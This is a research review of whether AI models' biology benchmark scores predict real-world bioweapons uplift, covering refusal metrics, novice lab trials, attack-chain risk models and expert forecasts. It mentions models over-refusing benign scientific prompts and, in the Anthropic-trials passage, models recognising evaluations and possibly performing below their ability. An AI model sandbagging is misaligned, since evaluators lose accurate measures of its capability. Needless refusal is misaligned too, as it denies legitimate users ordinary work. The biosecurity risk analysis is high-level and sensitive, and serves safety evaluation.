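Mahato also tried using other language models to check what hazardous information remained in an answer, which would help with the problem of hedged answers. When Mahato deliberately changed an answer, the checkers identified the direction of the change in 36% to 59% of cases, far below the 90% required to count as reliable. "Uplift" in the study's title means a change in benchmark results. All the data come from models, and Mahato does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk.

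### Combining capability with refusal

An obvious fix is to combine how much a model knows with how often it answers. Suppose one model could answer 80% of a set of hazardous questions correctly but refuses 90% of them, while another could answer 40% correctly and refuses half. If each model is equally likely to refuse whether or not it knows the answer, users would get correct answers to 8% of the questions from the first model and 20% from the second. The second model is riskier by this measure, although a knowledge benchmark would rank it as much safer.

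This combined score is better than either of its parts for comparing two models offered through the same kind of service. It is misleading when users can remove the refusals, as they may be able to with open weights, because the first model would then give twice as many correct answers as the second. The ranking therefore depends on how people will get access to the models, which neither a knowledge score nor a refusal rate measures.

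Mahato measured something close to this combined score, the share of WMDP's biology questions that users got correct answers to. In an exploratory part of the study, a safeguard added to Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the system a J of 0.60 on the *RefusalBench* prompts but lowered the share of WMDP questions answered correctly by only five percentage points. This isn't necessarily a failure, because WMDP tests knowledge and the safeguard was supposed to stop practical help. But it means that a safeguard can greatly improve discrimination on one test while only slightly reducing the hazardous knowledge that users receive on another.

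Mahato compares systems on each measure separately and ranks one above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On benign and dual-use prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks above Opus 4.7 because both refuse all the dual-use prompts and Opus 4.6 refuses fewer benign ones. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 can't be ranked against each other because Grok refuses fewer prompts of both kinds, which is better for benign prompts but worse for dual-use ones. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much wrongly refusing a scientist matters compared with giving a hazardous answer.

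Even if everyone agreed on those weights, the result would have no absolute scale. Marshall and colleagues describe their refusal scores as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift.

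## Whether high scores make novices more capable

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether models that score well on knowledge tests make beginners more capable. Both used leading models from mid-2025, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, beginners with models answered hard biology questions far more accurately than beginners with only the internet, and often more accurately than experts. In the second, Active Site, a research non-profit, had beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Those with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without them.

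### Answering questions with a model's help

The first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), was a joint project of the American firm Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. It used questions from eight sets, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology.

Ten people without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered the written questions over two months. Each alternated between using models and using ordinary internet resources, so their own ability affected their results in both conditions. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. The longest task allowed 13 hours. People with models could consult several, including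 OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, so people were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares p ÷ (1 − p) in the two groups, where p is the accuracy. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to a rise from 5% to between 12% and 27%, a large gain even at the lower end.

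| Task | Score without models | Score with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The VCT's all-or-nothing scoring makes its gain look bigger than it might otherwise. If each question had seven statements and people judged each one independently, these scores would mean people judged about 65% of statements correctly without models and 83% with them.

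The long virology problem was the only one of the eight sets on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper behind the task, so nobody needed a model to find it. They suspect this removed much of the advantage of having a model, but they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison favored the beginners, who could spend up to an hour and a half on a question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The extra time doesn't affect the measured uplift, since beginners without models had the same time as those with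 them.

Models often scored higher on their own than beginners did when using them. The best model scored 49.2% on molecular biology, nearly twice the score of beginners using models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the beginners scored 42.2%. The beginners scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, with 27.8% compared with the best model's 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of that test's questions online, and the team stopped collecting answers to it early.

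A model's test score can overstate how much it helps beginners, even on the same questions, because they may lose some of its accuracy when they can't tell which answers to trust. Most beginners who had models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, which makes sense on a written test because a beginner is unlikely to improve a virology answer by editing it.

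Much of the uplift in this study may come from people copying the models' answers, which was enough for the written questions. In a laboratory, a beginner who copies a model's advice correctly still has to make the experiment work.

The study also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. The abstract contains the stronger claim that participants reported little difficulty. Some participants may have run into a refusal without mentioning it, so the figure is weaker evidence about safeguards than a count of refusals would be.

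### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial, the largest yet to test beginners in a wet lab. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

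The organisers gave participants goals but no protocols, so participants had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The organisers blocked the internet group from using language models, including the summaries in search engines. The other group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, so those filters can't explain a lack of uplift. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus in the trial was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself.

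The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three tasks in the core sequence (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
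| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Entire core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages for the core sequence represent five people without models and four with them. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models. Its P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that models help with the sequence, or that they have no effect.

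The model group did better on four of the five single tasks, most clearly in growing cells. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but met it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, so the P value of 0.025 is suggestive at most.

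They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model group. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) This result is less decisive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps in a row.

### The estimate of 1.4

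After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that produces a range of probable values for an effect. They assumed that the effects of language models on different tasks are related but not identical, so results from the other tasks could help estimate the effect on a task that few people completed. They also allowed for some participants being better than others at every task.

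For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift ratio is 1.42, with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Access to models could therefore do anything from cutting success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability that models help is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

These figures are the best available estimate of how models from mid-2025 affected beginners' performance in a laboratory, but they depend on the assumption that results from one task are informative about another. This is questionable when the tasks differ so much. On the easiest task, 78% of people succeeded without models, so the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them could not have exceeded 1.28.

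A small gain per task could in principle become a large one over a long procedure. If three independent tasks each had a ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial gives little support for such compounding, since Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence is lower than their estimate for a typical task.

### What 153 people can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the planned effect, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had little chance of detecting even a doubling.

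Suppose the true success rates are p = 6% without models and q = 12% with them, and let m be their average, 9%. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The answer is about 356 people per group, or 712 in all. With a one-sided test like Active Site's, 1.645 replaces 1.96 and the answer is about 281 per group. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have taken success from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a real doubling nearly two times out of three.

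Even a trial this small is informative. The model group would have finished with fewer successes than the internet group about 7% of the time if models doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, and about 43% of the time if they made no difference. This result is therefore about six times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the success rate. It should lower estimates of the effect, but it isn't conclusive.

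The ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That is also hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the one on written questions, which Zhang and colleagues' participants got right about three and a half times as often with models. The two intervals overlap slightly, because the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' range corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4.

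The trial measured people's success rate with models better than it measured how much the models changed that rate. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters had expected. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The author also thinks it helped settle a disagreement about how much beginners can do without models.

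### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot suggests the opposite, but it is far too small to be strong evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, four scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico studied ten employees there who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Each had about three days to put a ready-made piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce a protein.

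On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when people had to grow the bacteria and start producing the protein. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished either way, chance would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

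The results after a second attempt are unclear. The text gives four successes out of five with ChatGPT and three out of five without it, but describes only two successes in the internet group, one on each attempt. A figure caption, quoted in the commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), gives the ChatGPT group one more success than the internet group, which fits the totals of four and three.

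Specialists also offered help to participants who got stuck, for instance with the wording of a prompt. The success rates therefore don't measure what either group could have done unaided, and the help may have narrowed the gap between them.

The pilot is more useful for the scientists' observations of people using the models. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. A model could have either problem and still score well on a written test.

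The Los Alamos scientists recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task most people can already do leaves no room for uplift. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, with a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, but that low rate is also why the trial couldn't detect a doubling. A very hard task can show that a model turns beginners into competent technicians, but it is poorly suited to detecting a small increase in a low success rate.

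### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Active Site kept its participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND used these records to investigate why the models hadn't helped more, and published the results in November in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method of joining them before doing any work by hand. Participants can make these choices entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

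In the model group, 60 of the 77 people had requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right pieces, so the original analysis counted only four people as failing to choose correctly. Only 12 people then succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. That would fit the view that tacit knowledge was the main barrier.

But many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

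| Stage of the DNA task, model group | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, so up to 41% of them succeeded, not the 21% that the original count implied. Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had the wrong plan and 17 had a workable plan that they couldn't carry out. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded, or twice as many. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

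Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts, though people can also make wrong choices without it. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

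The re-analysis explains why models didn't help people more, but it is less clear that wrong advice left them worse off than a search engine would have. The figures above cover only the model group, and the internet group's success rate on the DNA task was almost the same (18%, compared with 16% for the model group). People who searched the internet may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often.

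### Weighing the explanations

Wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for failures on the DNA task, but it accounts for only some of them. More than half of the people with a workable plan still didn't succeed, so manual skill or some other difficulty in the laboratory mattered too.

Manual skill was less of an obstacle in growing cells. In the internet group, 55% managed the task, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. The model group made its clearest gain on this task. Text therefore seems able to help at least somewhat with tacit knowledge, and the need for such knowledge doesn't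 seem to stop everyone who lacks formal training.

Poor use of the models probably also played a part. Participants had only four hours of training with models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model identify what went wrong. Benchmark questions come from experts who know the technical terms and which details matter, whereas a beginner may leave out a detail the model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models from mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than newer ones do.

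People who used models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which seems to count against this explanation. But the estimate was very imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

METR's post emphasises that a trial measures the model and the user together. A trial can underestimate what the same model would do for someone who had learned to use it well, or once other developers had built better tools around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on a person's starting expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. Nearly all participants in these studies were beginners, so the results may not hold for a trained biologist moving into a new speciality.

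The models have also changed since the trial. Even the newest OpenAI model in it, GPT-5, became available only about two weeks before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. This is a reasonable prediction for a task in which 31 people failed because of a bad plan, but no laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection AI's trial of Beam used such models, but its participants only wrote plans.

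Newer models are least likely to help with problems that the models could already answer well in 2025. Where people failed because they couldn't do the physical work, improving the written advice might change little. Only 29 people in the trial reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, so it is hard to judge how much of the remaining failure is of that kind.

### Using benchmark rank as a stand-in

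These results support using benchmarks to predict how well beginners will answer similar questions with a model's help, but give much less support for using them to predict what beginners will achieve in a laboratory. Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about assembling DNA. Yet DNA assembly was the one task on which the model group did worse than the internet group.

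One reason a higher score may not make novices more capable is that benchmarks report an average, while a laboratory procedure can fail at its weakest step. Suppose a person must get all five steps of a procedure right and can use one of two hypothetical models. The first gives good advice 95% of the time on four steps and 20% of the time on the fifth. The second gives good advice 75% of the time on every step. The first has the higher average, 80% to 75%. But if the steps are independent, it gives good advice on all five only about 16% of the time, compared with about 24% for the second. The lower-ranked model would be more useful for the complete procedure.

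A better proxy would test the steps where beginners are known to fail, using prompts like those beginners write. The transcripts make this possible for the DNA task, since an evaluator can test a new model on the same choice without recruiting participants. Nothing comparable exists for chemistry, which none of these studies covered, though Active Site mentions chemical synthesis as a possible subject for later trials.

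Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested whether models rank in the same order on a benchmark as they do by uplift. Participants in both studies could switch between models, so the results don't show which one helped more. A trial could randomly assign people to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model, but the difference would probably be smaller than the difference between a model and no model. If 8% of people completed a procedure with one model and 10% with another, the trial would need about 3,200 people per group, by the formula above.

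A trial would need far fewer people if it measured a step that about half of them could complete. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would take about 170 people per group, which would make the trial larger than Active Site's but still feasible. The trial would show which model helped more at that step, but Active Site acknowledges that success at a single step is a less direct measure of whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

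## Whether uplift in a trial shows how likely an attack is

A trial large enough to settle how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory still wouldn't show how likely an attack is. Somebody also has to decide to attack, get through all the other stages, and harm people at the end. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues combine these in a formula for each kind of attack:

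expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attack.

A laboratory trial measures only part of P. If a model doubles P from 0.02% to 0.04% and there are ten attempts a year, it adds one successful attack every 500 years on average. If there is only one attempt every ten years, it adds one every 50,000 years, though the trial result would be the same.

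A model could also change N, because people may be more willing to try an attack that looks achievable. A trial can't detect this, since the organisers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. Even a model that gives no real help could increase the number of attempts by making people overconfident, although most of the extra attempts would presumably fail.

### Success as a product of stages

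If an attacker must complete several stages, P is the product of the chances of completing each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages completes the next one. The table shows an invented example with five unnamed stages.

| | Chance of completing each stage | Chance of completing all five | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1 |
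| Model doubles the first stage | 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| Model raises the three middle stages by half | 0.5, 0.15, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.000675 | 3.4 |

In the second row, the model makes success at the first stage certain, so a trial of that stage would show a very large uplift. But the chance of completing all five stages rises by only 0.0002, or two extra successes in ten thousand attempts. In the third row, no single stage shows such a large uplift, yet the overall chance more than triples.

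This is the basis of the bottleneck argument, that better information achieves little while other stages remain hard. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a version of it, noting that no harm can occur until somebody physically tests and releases something. It concluded that the models available at the time didn't meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

The argument is right about absolute numbers but can mislead about ratios. When the success rates of the stages are multiplied together, doubling the rate for an easy stage has the same effect as doubling it for a hard one. But hard stages have more room for improvement. If half of people complete a stage, its success rate can at most double, whereas if a tenth complete it, the rate could rise tenfold.

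The third row also shows how trials of single stages could miss a large combined effect. By the formula used earlier for Active Site's trial, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at one stage would take about 290 people per group, nearly four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of all five stages together, even if it were legal, would need about 118,000 people per group to detect a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04%.

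Multiplying results from separate trials can also give the wrong answer, because the people who reach a late stage are not typical. If one person in ten always succeeded at two laboratory stages and everyone else always failed at both, separate trials would find a 10% success rate at each stage. Multiplying those rates would give 1%, but the true chance of completing both stages is 10%. Anterola and colleagues therefore define each stage's probability for a particular type of attacker who has already reached that stage. Few trials report probabilities like these.

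### When there is more than one route

The product also assumes that a stage can succeed in only one way. If several routes lead through it, the attacker fails only if all of them fail. When the routes are independent and the attacker can try each one, the chance of getting through is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

where each r is the chance of success by one route. If the last stage in the example had three such routes, each with a 10% chance, the stage's probability would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of completing all five stages would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.00054 without any improvement in a single route.

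Anterola and colleagues think an attacker has several possible routes for obtaining materials and for delivery, two stages usually described as bottlenecks. Treating either stage as a single obstacle would understate the risk. It would do so by less if the routes tend to fail for the same reason, or if the attacker has the time and money to try only one. But a model might help an attacker who can try only one route by steering them to the best one, and a trial of one prescribed route would not show that help.

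The barriers can also change. Anterola and colleagues say that AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation could make some practical problems solvable by software. They think bottlenecks provide real but temporary protection today, and that somebody needs to keep checking whether it still holds. They acknowledge that experts still dispute how many routes exist and how far success at one stage predicts success at the next.

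### What the model shows about biology tests

Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages and looked for a test that could supply the missing probabilities. They wanted a test on which models could still score higher, that people outside a single company had validated, and that covered all six stages. None of the tests they considered met all three conditions. The table shows their assessment of five of those tests.

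| Test | Room for higher scores | Validation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Several organisations | One stage |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | OpenAI, with an outside firm | Planning |
| ProtocolQA with written answers | Little | OpenAI's version | Early stages |
| TroubleshootingBench, a newer laboratory test | Yes | Mainly OpenAI | Laboratory stages |
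| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not applicable | Anthropic only | Nearly the whole chain |

Anthropic's trials come closest in coverage, but outsiders can't repeat them, and the results don't show a clear trend. Anthropic found an uplift ratio in written protocol scores of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a limit of 2 that it had set in advance. (The 2.53 reported earlier comes from a different measure.) It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that newer models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and such a model might perform below its ability.

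Amazon's study covered all the stages too, but only through experts' opinions of written plans.

Cybersecurity is easier to test. Evaluators can watch a model attempt all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network and count how often it finishes. Records of real breaches provide some check on estimates of how often attackers succeed. Biology has neither kind of evidence, so Anterola and colleagues assigned no values to N or h for biological attacks and did not propose a usable limit.

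Under one possible limit they described, experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. The limit might apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a doubling of P, so a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would meet this condition. That is cautious, but the gains would also have to be concentrated in the bottleneck stages, on the grounds that models have already reached the ceiling in the stages that depend mainly on information.

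This extra condition doesn't follow from the formula. In the invented example, a model that doubled the first stage would double the risk but fail the condition. The condition would make sense only if people were already near the ceiling at that stage without a model, leaving the model little to add.

### Whose uplift matters

GovAI's report on bioterrorism gave numbers for the terms that Anterola and colleagues did not quantify, for one narrow scenario in which one to five people try to start an epidemic. GovAI supposed that a trial had found that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a complex virus. It also supposed that AI could help people produce operational plans that experts judged satisfactory.

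These are GovAI's central estimates of who could do the laboratory work, and of how many of them would try in a given year.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus now | Able with the AI | Attempts per million able people, now | Attempts per million able people, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or a related field | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
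| Everyone else in the model | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Multiplying across the rows shows why people disagree about whether to study novices or experts. In the model, people with doctorates currently account for about 53% of attempts by people able to make a virus, although they make up less than 0.1% of the population. With the AI, their share falls to about 9% because their ability only doubles, while the share from people with bachelor's degrees rises from 35% to 69%.

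GovAI also assumed that the AI would double the rate of attempts among able people without doctorates. This is a judgement about motives, which a trial of skill could not confirm. Without this assumption, the increase would be much smaller.

After allowing for attempts that the authorities stop and attacks that don't spread, GovAI estimated that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range was 0.02% to 1.4% for the first estimate and 0.15% to 13% for the second, which overlaps most of the first range. Even a clear trial result would therefore leave the annual risk uncertain by a factor of nearly 100. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

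The case for concentrating on novices is that there are many of them and that trained people rarely carry out attacks. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. If few people have both the skill and the motive, a model that gives many more people the skill could make an attack much more likely.

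People who would rather study trained users reply that novices are the last to benefit. A biologist knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and may need help with only one stage. A model could therefore be dangerous when used by trained people well before any novice trial detected uplift. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, also criticise existing benchmarks for overlooking how models help people who already have skills. Anterola and colleagues agree that many evaluations focus on novices and say this makes it hard to track progress towards more advanced threats.

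Trained users might also cause more harm when they succeed, which would raise h as well as P. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. Its scenario mostly concerns the spread of existing skills to more people, so its estimates leave out much of this danger. GovAI suggests treating the estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such systems.

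Neither novices nor experts are obviously the more important group. If 100 novices each have a 0.02% chance of success and one expert has a 2% chance, each group contributes 0.02 expected successes, and doubling either group's chance adds the same amount. The expert's uplift would be easier to measure, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would still take about 1,140 people in each arm of a trial, and it would be hard to find that many comparable experts. Because experts differ so much in experience, it may be better to give each of them two similar tasks, one with the model and one without.

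GovAI's figures suggest that the most important group could be people with a science degree but no laboratory doctorate, who account for the most attempts once the AI is available. Active Site's trial and Amazon's chemical trial recruited people with less training in the subject, so neither result applies directly to this group.

### Whether tacit knowledge still blocks novices

The novice argument depends on whether a model can help with the practical parts of the work. If it can't, the middle stages in the invented example don't change, however good its explanations become.

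Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In the final version of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities that somebody could describe in words, so a model might be able to teach them. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, they hold that knowledge is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words.

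Brent and McKelvey support this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. His notes describe choosing between alternatives and solving unexpected problems, which goes beyond following a recipe. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses.

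They also questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a hazardous virology procedure and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude from this that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without formal training. But one case, chosen because he succeeded, can't show how many similar people would fail. It is also weak evidence for uplift from AI, because he had no language model. If the internet was enough for him, the baseline is higher than many people assume, and a model may add less for someone like him.

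The conversations with the models show what the models wrote, but not whether a beginner could have asked the right questions or put the answers into practice. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* says AI might lower the practical barrier, or might only make the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy".

Other writers think the barrier is harder to overcome. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire by practising with a mentor, not by reading. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar describes how the need for tacit knowledge and organisational problems have held back both states and terrorists. These arguments are general rather than replies to Brent and McKelvey, but they suggest why good instructions might not be enough. Someone following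 a method written in one laboratory may have to adapt it to different equipment and materials in another.

Brent and McKelvey reasonably doubt that the skills scientists usually learn from a mentor can be learned only that way, and the internet group in Active Site's trial did better at growing cells than the organisers expected. But a novice may not learn a skill in time even if it can be described, and only about one in twenty of the people with models completed the trial's core sequence. For now, tacit knowledge seems to lower the chance of success at some stages without reducing it to zero.

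### Asking forecasters instead

Since no trial covers the whole chain, researchers have asked people to estimate the final risk directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which language models reached a certain level of capability by early 2026.

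The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is a direct attempt to turn a benchmark result into a level of risk.

The institute also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the leading models' weights closed and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. On these estimates, the same AI capability could lead to very different levels of risk, depending on the safeguards.

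Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers would then imply a risk of about 1.5%.

A later survey by the institute casts doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters estimated a similar risk in connection with Active Site's trial. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had already met the condition and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But the experts in the first study may have expected a model that could match the virologists to be more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

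Parry and colleagues also asked how the result of a future trial would change estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the trial raised the estimated risk by a factor of only about 2.3.

That would make sense if the trial measured something that causes about a third of the risk. Multiplying a third of 0.3% by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, a tenfold increase, the same calculation gives 1.2%, and the forecasters' median was 1.3%. Nobody asked the forecasters to reason this way, and individual forecasts may have varied widely around the medians. Still, much of the remaining risk could come from sources that a trial with novices doesn't measure, such as trained attackers or laboratory accidents,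 which the question also included.

The actual trial result changed the forecasters' estimates less. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before seeing the result, the middle half of the 77 forecasters gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates were closer together afterwards, but the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they were right.

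### Why nobody can check the estimates

Researchers can check forecasts of test and trial results, and the record so far is mixed. Models matched the virologists years earlier than participants in the first study expected. In the second, the median forecaster expected far more people to succeed with models than did. In the group with models, 5.2% succeeded, while the median forecast was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists, who did worst. Forecasters underestimated progress on a benchmark and overestimated success in a laboratory, so there is no simple correction for their estimates of epidemics.

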